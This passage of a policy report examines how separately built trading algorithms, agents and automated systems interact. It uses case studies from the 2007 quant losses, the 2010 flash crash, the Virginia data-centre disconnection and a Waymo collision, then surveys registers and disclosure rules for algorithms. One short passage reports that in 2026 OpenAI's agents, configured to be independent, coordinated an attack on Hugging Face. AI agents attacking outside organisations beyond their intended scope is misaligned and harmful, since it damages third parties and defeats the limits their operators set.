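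The FSB found no direct measure of interactions between AI models. It suggested several indirect ones and cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and price volatility. An outage can provide evidence that traders rely on a system, but it doesn't identify those traders. The FSB also noted that there was still little evidence of AI-driven correlations affecting markets, which is only mildly reassuring because authorities had no direct way to measure such effects.

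The FSB's more recent work focuses on what firms should do themselves. In June, the FSB (2026) consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, including agents. In October, it called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Such triggers could prevent an individual agent's costly mistakes, but they would not show supervisors how agents at different firms affect one another.

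### Companies' agents and their customers' agents

These gaps matter less if agents from different owners seldom meet. In industry consultations, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely arranged such meetings and gave agents that dealt with outsiders narrow tasks and limited powers.

Only 6 of the 30 agents in the Index support Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, and all 6 are business platforms. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

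However, Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for advice on industry practice, too few to estimate how common a practice is across an economy. More importantly, customers may send their own agents without telling the company.

A company's carefully limited agent may also interact with much less restricted agents used by those customers. Staufer and colleagues rated browser agents among the most autonomous in the Index. Two of the five, Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started.

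Narrow powers help here. An agent that can only look up opening hours cannot be talked into issuing a refund, whoever is asking. But limits on each conversation do not limit the total cost. Suppose a shop's agent may offer 10% off to any customer who hesitates, and all purchases are the same size. If one human customer in twenty hesitates, the discounts cost 0.5% of sales at full price. If every customer sends an agent that routinely holds out for a better price, they cost 10%. No agent has malfunctioned or exceeded its powers, and the shop may see only that its customers have become harder to please. The shop could contain the loss with a daily cap on discounts, without having to identify the agents, but human customers would also lose the discount once the shop reached the cap.

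For now, serious failures between two companies' agents are probably uncommon, because companies rarely connect their agents and limit what they can do. Small, repeated losses from customers' agents are harder to rule out. None of these surveys measures how often customers' agents already use company services. A company could count the visits in its own logs that match the details published for the seven identifiable agents, but this would give only a minimum, because the remaining visits would include both people and agents that look like people.

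## Incidents in which separately built systems met

Surveys of agents and their tools rarely record a harmful encounter as it happens. After a large loss, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the encounter from records that no participant had at the time. They can work out which systems were hidden from whom, which rule responded wrongly, what ended the trouble, and whether knowing about the other systems would have prevented it. The most detailed reconstructions concern financial markets, because exchanges record every trade.

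### August 2007: funds holding the same shares

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful American hedge funds suffered record losses. The overall stock market hardly moved on the first two days of these losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%, almost all at funds that chose their shares with quantitative models.

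Most of these funds were *market-neutral*. They bought shares that their models ranked highly and sold short an equal value of shares ranked poorly, meaning that they borrowed those shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls, such a fund loses on the shares it bought and gains about as much on the shares it sold short. This does not protect it when another fund closes the same positions. The other fund's sales push down the prices of the highly ranked shares, and its purchases push up the prices of the poorly ranked ones, so anyone with a similar portfolio loses on both.

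Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo looked for traces of such a sale by simulating a simple strategy on about 3,700 US shares. Each day the simulated fund bought the previous day's losers and sold short the winners. The amount it held in share *i* was

−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)/*N*

where *R*ᵢ is the share's return the day before, *R*ₘ is the average return and *N* is the number of shares. Suppose this means buying $100 of a share that has just fallen and shorting $100 of one that has just risen. If each price moves back by 1%, the fund makes $2. Large one-day moves often do partly reverse, so the strategy usually makes money. But if somebody is selling off a big portfolio over several days, the falling share keeps falling and the rising one keeps rising, and the simulated fund loses. A run of losses therefore suggests that a sell-off is under way.

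The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, a total of 6.85%. That was 7.6 times the three-day standard deviation estimated from its 2006 returns. On 10 August it regained 5.92%. It lost 0.43% over the whole week, so anyone who looked only at weekly results would have noticed nothing odd.

The quick recovery suggests that forced selling had moved prices temporarily and that the companies' prospects had not changed. Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that at least one large fund sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales caused losses at funds with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses elsewhere.

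Borrowing made the losses much worse. The strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. A fund with $25 of capital for every $100 it held long and $100 it held short would have lost four times as much as the simulated fund, or 27.4% in three days. If it had kept all its positions, it would have regained 23.7% of its starting capital on 10 August and finished the four days down 3.7%. If it had halved its positions the evening before, it would have finished down 15.6%.

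A fund that cuts positions after a loss is treating the loss as a sign that its portfolio has become riskier. That rule is sensible for a fund on its own, but here much of the loss came from other funds following the same rule.

Khandani and Lo list among the likely causes a general lack of awareness of how crowded the strategy had become. In 2007 they also wrote that some professionals directly involved already knew what had happened. They withdrew this in a second paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), and concluded that participants "may not have been fully aware of the broader milieu" in which they operated. They suggest that several managers may have prudently reduced their borrowing at the start of August without realising how many others held the same shares.

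In the second paper, Khandani and Lo used trading data at five-minute intervals and found earlier signs of trouble. They ranked shares by five well-known measures that quantitative funds use, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. If funds were selling portfolios built on these measures, the shares with extreme rankings should have changed hands unusually often. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between shares, a figure that had never exceeded 5% before July. The simulated portfolios point to a first wave of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a second on the morning of 6 August.

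Firms that normally buy when others are selling also seem to have withdrawn. Some were themselves hedge funds, which, unlike an exchange's official market makers, had no obligation to keep trading. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July.

The episode ended without anyone switching anything off. Khandani and Lo suppose that the forced selling finished and new investors came in to buy cheaply. All of this evidence is indirect, and they ask readers to be sceptical of it. Their simulations also cannot show whether programs or worried managers decided to cut positions. If managers made most of those decisions, August 2007 is evidence about hidden similarity between portfolios more than about automated decisions.

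Knowing early enough how much money was following their strategy would probably have helped funds, because they could have borrowed less. Khandani and Lo expected any repeat in the near future to be milder because everybody now had a better idea of the total. The total is enough for this purpose, so no fund would need to reveal its holdings. During the sell-off itself, however, the same knowledge might have made things worse, because a manager who knows that twenty other funds hold the same shares has a strong reason to sell before they do.

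### 6 May 2010: a seller that followed trading volume

The flash crash of 2010 lasted 36 minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed the trades in more detail in *The Flash Crash*.

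The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

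Pacing sales by volume is normally cautious, because a busy market usually has many buyers and a large seller can sell more without moving the price. But volume includes every trade, even when one fast trader sells a contract to another a second after buying it.

Suppose that trading unrelated to the sale amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute, counting the first sale and all the resales. If *V* is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

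*B* + 0.09*mV*

Volume settles at 1.8 times *B* when *m* is 5 and at 10 times *B* when *m* is 10. If *m* is above about 11.1, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. At that point 9% times *m* exceeds 1, and the booksellers' prices exploded because their two factors also multiplied to more than 1. The fund knew the 9%, but *m* depended on other people's programs.

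Nobody has measured *m* for that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues put total volume at 14 times the size of the order, but this includes ordinary trading and the orders of many other sellers. According to figures from CME Group, the exchange's owner, 9% of volume came to about 1,330 contracts a minute from 2:30 to 2:35 and about 4,460 a minute from 2:40 to 2:45. The whole order would have taken 56 minutes at the first rate and 17 minutes at the second. The fund was therefore selling more than three times as fast in the later period, while prices were already falling.

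Trading volume was most clearly misleading just before the price hit its lowest point. In about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, traded over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the total, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. The 9% rule would have allowed the fund to sell nearly 5,000 more contracts based on the volume in those seconds, even though the high-frequency traders had taken almost none off the market.

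The biggest increase in volume over the whole fall in prices came from the group that Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic traders, which included firms trading on price differences between markets. In the 13 minutes of falling prices, this group bought about 221,000 contracts, compared with 21,000 in the same minutes of an average day earlier that week. High-frequency traders' share of trading fell to 29% that day, from 34% over the previous three days.

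### Fast traders that behaved as usual

By 2:45, the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The traders' combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on the four days studied, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order. As prices fell, their holdings responded to price changes much as they had on the days before.

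Fast traders routinely act just before a price moves. For example, if orders to buy only 100 contracts remain at a price of 1,000.00, a fast trader sells all 100, which pushes the price down, and immediately offers to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If slower traders keep selling, the fast trader buys back the 100 contracts at the lower price and makes $1,250, since each index point is worth $50 a contract. On a calm day, this makes prices move a few milliseconds earlier. When the market is already falling, it uses up the remaining buy orders at each price more quickly. The slower firms that normally stand ready to buy face bigger losses and withdraw.

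An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. Investors who were reducing their holdings sold more during the recovery than during the fall, about 145,000 contracts compared with 94,000, but more buyers had arrived. A single event can't show whether they came because of the pause or because prices were low.

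The pause applied only to the E-mini. Some individual shares kept falling after it recovered, partly because their owners had left instructions to sell automatically if the price dropped below a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 different shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

The exchange publishes prices and quantities for the E-mini but not traders' identities. Other traders could see heavy selling, but they could not tell that much of it came from one fund protecting its investments, or that this fund still had 40,000 contracts to sell. The fund could see the volume but not how much of it came from fast traders trading with one another.

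Announcing the order in advance might have attracted buyers, because a sale made for protection is less alarming than one prompted by bad news. But fast traders would also have learned that prices were about to fall, and they could have sold first. The fund could more simply have set its algorithm to stop selling if the price fell by, say, 2%, which required no information about anyone else. That would have left the sale unfinished and the fund less protected if the market kept falling.

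### The spoofer whom investigators missed

Chiodo and Müller explain the flash crash differently. They write that a small trader set it off in part by *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would misjudge supply or demand. In their account, the fast traders' programs treated the false orders as a real market movement and amplified it.

The trader was Navinder Singh Sarao, based in Britain. In its complaint, the CFTC (2015) described a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. On the day of the crash, these orders were worth about $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders at the time, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015). Sarao's program replaced or modified them 19,000 times before they disappeared. The CFTC (2016) later announced that Sarao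 had admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

The admission shows that Sarao broke the law that day, but not how much this contributed to the crash. *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, on the website FindKnowDo, treats these as separate questions. The CFTC itself made only a limited claim, through its expert, the finance professor Terence Hendershott. He wrote that the program contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and regulators believed this imbalance had made buyers scarce.

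The dates in the complaint suggest that spoofing alone was not enough to cause the crash on 6 May. Sarao also manipulated the price on 4, 5 and 10 May, and none of those days saw a comparable crash. Spoofing may still have been one of several necessary conditions. There is also a small problem with the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which uses 3 to 5 May as its normal days, because Sarao was active on two of them.

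Neither earlier investigation was likely to find the spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues worked from completed trades, which don't include cancelled orders. The regulators had the exchange's entire record of orders, but James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk that the investigators had not looked for spoofing because it "was not on their radar at all". The CFTC took nearly five years to accuse anyone.

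The regulators based part of their account of the trigger on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the two investigations' agreement about the large seller is not independent confirmation. Other researchers can't easily check the finding, because the trading records are confidential and the CFTC later cut off academic access to such data.

Chiodo and Müller also say that the main indices fell by about 9% and almost fully recovered within 36 minutes. The E-mini fell 5.1% after the large sale began. Its highest and lowest prices that day were nearly 10% apart, so the 9% fall apparently includes losses from before the sale.

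The emphasis on spoofing makes the flash crash a weaker example of algorithmic collision. Chiodo and Müller use the term for systems that were each acceptable alone, and Sarao's program was illegal regardless of who else was trading. The large seller and the fast traders fit the term much better, because their programs were lawful and worked as intended, and the harm came from the combination.

### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital's own software

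Chiodo and Müller's other financial example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of the firm's servers. The firm's software then failed to record completed orders as complete, so it kept repeating them. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, and its shares lost 75% of their value.

Chiodo and Müller include the case because a few algorithms inside one organisation combined in a way nobody intended. The speed of the loss resembles the flash crash, but here one company owned both the program that placed the orders and the record that should have stopped it. The company could have inspected both and tested them together before the market opened.

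Knight's software would have sent its orders again even if a person had answered every one by hand, so not being able to see the other firms' algorithms it traded with did not cause the fault. A complete description of every other program in the market would not have helped, but a check that compared the number of shares bought with the number ordered would have, and Knight could have built one from its own data.

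The Knight incident was therefore a failure of internal testing and isn't evidence of harm from hidden counterparties. It is still a useful comparison because it shows that a huge loss can occur at machine speed without one. When investigators find two programs feeding each other, it is worth asking who owned them before blaming ignorance of the other system.

### July 2024: data centres and a power line in Virginia

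In July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the incident. Two protective rules caused the disconnection.

One rule controlled a power line. When a fault such as a lightning strike occurs, automatic equipment disconnects the line and reconnects it shortly afterwards, because many faults clear by themselves. If the fault is still there, each reconnection makes the voltage in the area dip again. The other rule, in the data centres' backup systems, counted these dips. One brief dip is usually harmless, but several close together can mean the supply is failing, so the backup system then switches the computers to the data centre's own power.

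Each rule is reasonable on its own. Suppose a line tries to reconnect three times and each backup system switches over at the third dip. The line's attempts test whether one fault has cleared, but the backup systems count each dip as a sign that the whole supply is unreliable. Every backup system in the area registers the same dips, so they all switch over at about the same moment. The grid suddenly has far more generation than demand, and its frequency rises.

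The data centres could not tell from the voltage that several dips came from the same line, and the grid operator could not see the settings of the backup counters inside private buildings. No owner needed to hide anything from a competitor. Prior knowledge would probably have helped more here than in either market crash. A grid operator that knew the counters' limits could allow fewer attempts to reconnect or space them further apart, and data centres could choose different limits so that they didn't all disconnect at once. Neither side would have had a reason to exploit the information, since both benefit from a stable supply.

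### Driverless machines and isolated agents

The Waymo taxi that hit a Serve delivery robot in December 2024 had correctly classified the robot as an inanimate object but lacked information about how it would move. Information about how Serve's robots approach a ramp might have led the car to brake earlier. However, the public account relies on a news report and company statements, which are much weaker evidence than a record of every trade.

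The bystander's video of the later standoff between three companies' robotaxis in Austin is even weaker evidence. It doesn't show whether three cars from one company would have done better in the same narrow street.

Developers can also wrongly assume that their systems will meet no others. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes the agents' settings as "meant to be independent".

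### How far the cases can be trusted

The table leaves out the Austin standoff and the OpenAI agents, because the evidence above is too thin to fill every column.

| Case | What was hidden | Rule that misjudged the situation | What ended it | Would knowing beforehand have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | How many other funds held the same shares | Cut positions after a loss | Probably the end of forced selling and the arrival of new buyers | Yes, if funds had known early enough to borrow less |
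| Flash crash, May 2010 | Who was selling, how much remained, and how much of the volume was resale | Sell 9% of recent volume at any price | Prices steadied after a five-second pause | Unclear, since fast traders could have used the information to sell first |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Completed orders, from the firm's own software | Place an order again until the record shows it as complete | It lasted 45 minutes | No, the fault was internal |
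| Data centres, July 2024 | The limits in the backup systems, and the single source of the dips | Leave the grid after several voltage dips | The data centres moved to backup power | Probably |
| Waymo and Serve, December 2024 | How the robot would move next | Treat the robot as an inanimate object | The car braked | Perhaps |

These cases came to attention because something went wrong, so they don't show how often separately built systems meet without trouble. Programs that pace their sales by volume also run on uneventful days, which nobody investigates. Estimating the risk would require counting those days.

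Some of the researchers also looked at ordinary periods. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it, so they could tell that fast traders had not changed their behaviour much. Khandani and Lo ran their simulated strategy over more than twelve years. It showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing, which suggests that funds using the strategy became more exposed to trouble elsewhere over the following decade. There is no similar baseline for the robot collision, such as the number of delivery robots Waymo's cars had already passed safely.

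Investigators also tend to find the causes they look for. The regulators who studied the flash crash had Sarao's orders in their files and overlooked them, and the same records may contain other causes that no one has noticed. For August 2007, the funds' own records, which were the most important ones, never became public.

Hindsight also makes the missing information look easier to use than it was. Kirilenko and colleagues could sort all 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini on 6 May 2010 into groups because they knew what each account had done by the end of the day. A trader with the full list that morning would have had no reason to pick out the account about to sell 75,000 contracts. The useful facts were the order's size and the 9% rule, and the order began only 13 minutes before prices reached their lowest point.

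## Registers, licences and disclosure rules already in force or proposed

Chiodo and Müller found no comprehensive register of deployed algorithms in May 2025, and there was still none in December 2026. But governments and exchanges have built many partial registers, some very detailed. Competitors usually cannot access the most detailed ones, and most of the open registers omit the systems a company would want to look up.

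### Algorithm codes on European exchanges

Financial regulators ask for more information about algorithms than anyone else. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer makes decisions such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. A firm that trades this way must notify its own national regulator and the regulator of each exchange it uses. The firm's national regulator can then demand a description of its strategies, limits and tests.

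The firm must also give each algorithm a code and use it in every market where the algorithm trades. Order records have separate fields for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. Exchanges keep these records and give them to regulators on request.

Such a code would have let regulators link all the orders from the program that sold 9% of trading volume in the 2010 flash crash, but it would not have revealed the program's 9% rule or how many contracts it still had to sell.

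Other traders generally cannot see the codes. The EU's original rules on publishing share trades included a public marker for algorithmic trades, but it did not show whose algorithm was involved or what the algorithm was doing. Traders also learn little from such a marker where algorithms are common. Hendershott and Riordan's *Algorithmic Trading and the Market for Liquidity* (2013) found that algorithms accounted for 52% of the volume of market orders in Germany's 30 leading shares in January 2008.

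MiFID II also requires firms to test an algorithm before using it or changing it substantially. Exchanges must provide a realistic simulated market that includes disorderly conditions, and their members must certify that they have tested their algorithms. This comes closer to joint testing than most rules do, but firms still test their programs against the exchange's systems and simulated trading, not against the programs their rivals will run in the live market.

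Regulators have enforced these rules against weak internal controls, but the fines are not evidence that firms label their orders correctly. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, who had kept the EU rules after Brexit, fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, and Germany's regulator fined its European subsidiary nearly €13 million. Citigroup could have prevented the sale with a stricter limit on order size, without knowing anything about other traders' systems.

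Germany introduced order labels before the rest of the EU. Under its High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, traders have had to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm since April 2014. The act also introduced a licence for high-frequency trading firms, fees for sending too many orders and minimum price steps, so a simple comparison of trading before and after the act cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

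### Exchange approval in India

In Europe, the trading firm chooses its algorithm's identifier. Under rules that India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued in February 2025, the exchange issues the identifier for retail investors' algorithms, and brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer. If customers cannot see how an algorithm works, its provider must also register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm and register it again when its logic changes. The exchange can stop all orders that carry a particular identifier.

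Investors who write their own programs need to register only those that send more than ten orders a second. A program that sends nine a second could place about 200,000 orders in a trading day without being registered. This threshold makes sense for protecting an exchange's computers from overload, but it would not identify programs that interact badly while acting slowly, like the two booksellers' programs, which changed their prices only once a day.

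The exchange, the broker and SEBI can see which algorithm sent an order, but other investors cannot. SEBI planned to apply the rules from August 2025 but postponed them twice, and they became binding on all brokers only in April 2026. From 5 January 2026, brokers that had missed interim deadlines could not sign up new retail customers for algorithmic trading.

### Registering programmers and inspecting code in the United States

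The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, registers people instead of programs. Since January 2017, anyone at a member firm who is mainly responsible for designing a share-trading algorithm, or for changing one significantly, has had to register as a securities trader and pass an exam. The public can look up registered people on FINRA's website, but ordinary traders hold the same registration, so an entry does not show whether someone writes algorithms or what those algorithms do.

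In 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many trading firms to keep their source code available for inspection by the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would put trade secrets at risk. A revised version in 2016 would have required either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners for access to the code, and would have covered about 120 firms. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and replaced it with general principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading.

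Even under the original version, only the government would have seen the code. Officials would also have found trading programs much harder to check than the booksellers' two pricing rules, because the combined effect of trading programs depends on market conditions as well as code.

| Rule | What officials can learn | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, EU | Which algorithm sent each order; on request, strategies and test results | At most, that an algorithm took part in a completed trade |
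| Order labels, Germany | Which algorithm sent each order | Nothing about a particular order |
| SEBI rules, India | Which approved algorithm sent each order | Nothing about a particular order |
| FINRA registration, US | Who is responsible for designing algorithms | That a named person is a registered securities trader |
| Regulation AT, US (withdrawn) | The source code, if officials asked for it | Nothing |

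### What order labels have made measurable

Studies have more often used labels to examine algorithmic trading than examined the labels themselves. *The Causal Impact of Algorithmic Trading on Market Quality* (Aggarwal and Thomas, 2014) uses data from India's National Stock Exchange that mark every order as algorithmic or not. In January 2010 the exchange began letting traders place their computers next to its own. Algorithmic trading then grew more in some shares than in others, so the researchers could compare similar shares. Those with more algorithmic trading had lower trading costs and fewer extreme price movements within the day.

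This is some evidence that trading algorithms help markets on ordinary days, but it does not rule out rare, severe collisions. The study was possible because the exchange had recorded where each order came from, whereas the researchers who studied Amazon and German petrol stations had to guess who was using an algorithm.

A 2024 SEBI study of share derivatives similarly attributed most trading profits in the most recent financial year to algorithms, which earned 97% of foreign investors' profits and 96% of the profits of firms trading with their own money. Individuals mostly lost money. Retail investors could learn from the study that they faced algorithms in general, but not which algorithm was on the other side of a particular trade.

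Hendershott and Riordan's German data came from a voluntary arrangement. Before order labels were compulsory, the exchange offered lower fees to members who declared that their orders came from algorithms. Members could still give up the discount to keep their use of algorithms secret.

None of these studies measures whether labels prevent harm. A regulator could test this by introducing labels for some shares before others. Any benefit would probably come from how officials used the information, so the test would also have to track how often they intervened.

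### China's filing system

China's system is the closest thing to a general register of algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose online recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. Besides social media feeds, the rules cover scheduling and decision-making algorithms, one of their five categories, which includes software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

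Companies filing an algorithm in China submit a description of it and an assessment of its risks. The public can look up a shorter entry with the algorithm's name, owner, type and purpose. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. China later added filing requirements for generative AI, and 302 generative services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

These figures include only the services on the lists, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate without an independent count of all the services the rules cover. A company that fails to file its recommendation algorithm risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is very little for a large platform.

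A company could use the Chinese register to confirm that a delivery platform uses an algorithm to assign riders, though it would probably know this already. An entry does not show how the algorithm will respond to the company's system. A small seller's repricing script would normally not be listed, because it does not influence public opinion.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires a database of AI systems for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must register these systems before selling them or putting them to use. An entry includes the developer's name, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system, but private companies generally do not have to.

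Most of the database will be open to the public. Entries on policing and migration will be in a restricted section, and systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, belong in national registers instead. Ordinary pricing software, trading algorithms and shopping agents are not on the list of high-risk uses.

The database therefore has two gaps for someone trying to find out which systems theirs will meet. It leaves out most of the systems in the collisions described so far. For a listed product, it shows where the developer offers it but usually not which private companies use it. For example, a bank could learn that a credit-scoring system is on sale in France, but not that another bank has bought it.

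There is also no record yet of how well developers comply with the database's requirements. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that belong in the database. The European Commission had also proposed dropping the registration of systems whose developers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final agreement kept it. This registration matters because developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and outsiders cannot question that decision unless they know the system exists.

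### How complete public registers are

Governments have kept registers of their own algorithms for several years, and auditors have checked some of them. Disclosure is easier for public bodies in one respect, because they have no competitors to protect trade secrets from.

| Register or disclosure rule | What a check found |
|---|---|
| Dutch government algorithm register | In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies. Only 5% were in the register, which was not compulsory. |
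| UK records of algorithmic tools | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for its departments. |
| US federal lists of AI uses | In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 uses between them. Fifteen of the 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. |
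| New York City's rule on hiring software | Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published the required audit. |

The Dutch figure is the most useful, because the auditors compared the register with a separate count of systems. They had to ask the public bodies what they used, though, so that count may have missed some systems. The British figure was not compared with a separate count, so it suggests slow progress but does not show how many tools were missing.

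If 5% of systems are in a register and owners register independently of one another, the chance that two randomly chosen systems are both listed is one in 400. Such a register is almost useless for finding pairs that might interact badly. It would be more useful if owners were more likely to register their riskiest systems.

Not finding an entry is also weak evidence that a system does not exist. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a public body uses an algorithm for some task, and that 5% of such algorithms are listed. If the company finds no entry, the probability falls only to 48.7%. If 95% were listed, it would fall below 5%.

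Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. But employers largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring to fall under the rule. Wright and colleagues found no published audit for 373 of the employers they studied, and could not tell whether these employers were breaking the rule, used no such tool, or had decided that theirs didn't count. They called this "null compliance".

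Enforcement was weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Compulsory registration therefore works only if somebody is able and willing to search for missing entries.

Wikipedia's bot approval system works better partly because ordinary editors can see what a bot does and report it, while few outsiders can observe an employer's hiring software.

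### Telling people that they face a machine

Other laws require disclosure at the moment of contact. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The duty covers only contact with people, so it applies when a customer's AI agent writes to a human shop assistant but not when the agent fills in an order form that only the shop's software reads.

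California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Owners can comply by disclosing the bot, and those who don't intend to mislead anyone don't have to disclose it. The law creates no register of active bots.

Since November 2025, New York State has required any business that uses customers' personal data to set individual prices by algorithm to say so next to the price. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the law by the National Retail Federation, a US trade group.

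This notice is unusual because competitors can read it as easily as customers can. A rival shop that sees it learns that an algorithm set the price, which bordeebook and profnath apparently did not know about each other. But the law does not cover software like theirs, which based its prices on a competitor's price rather than on personal data. A company could therefore comply fully while running a repricing program that nobody else knows about.

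### Laws that cover AI companies, models and cars

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that cover the most powerful AI models and focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has had similar rules since January 2026, but gives developers 15 days to report incidents.

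These laws apply to the company that builds a model, not to the businesses that use it. A shop owner could read a developer's safety framework but could not learn whether the shop next door has an agent built on that developer's model. The incident reports go to state officials and concern serious harm, so a costly loop between two ordinary pricing programs would not normally count. The reports will be more useful for finding dangerous faults in a model than for learning where it is used.

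Driverless cars are a partial exception to the general lack of useful registers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a permit to test or deploy them on public roads and publishes the names of the companies that hold one. Waymo can find out which other companies are allowed to run driverless cars in the state before it meets their vehicles. The list does not cover pavement delivery robots like the one a Waymo taxi hit in West Hollywood.

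Since May 2026, Texas has also required companies to have state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. The standoff between three companies' cars in Austin happened about five months later. The companies already knew about one another, and the state's conditions cover things such as insurance, traffic law and how a car stops safely if its software fails. A car can meet all of these conditions and still be unable to coordinate with another car on which should reverse.

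### Senator Warner's registry of trusted agents

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a register for agents that act for consumers online. He released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It is not law, and it was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

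The bill is mainly about competition between online services. Under the June draft, any service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States would have to let people use an agent of their choice to shop, post or manage their accounts. The agent could connect through a special interface only after its provider had registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Warner's office, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), calls the result a registry for trusted AI agents.

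Several details of the U.S. Senate draft limit how much anyone could learn from the registry:

- Registration covers the provider of an agent, not each copy of it. The registration rules do not require the provider to name the underlying model or to register again after an update.
- The FTC could let providers register by simply declaring that they meet the conditions. It or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.
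- People who run their own agent count as providers, so they would have to register too.
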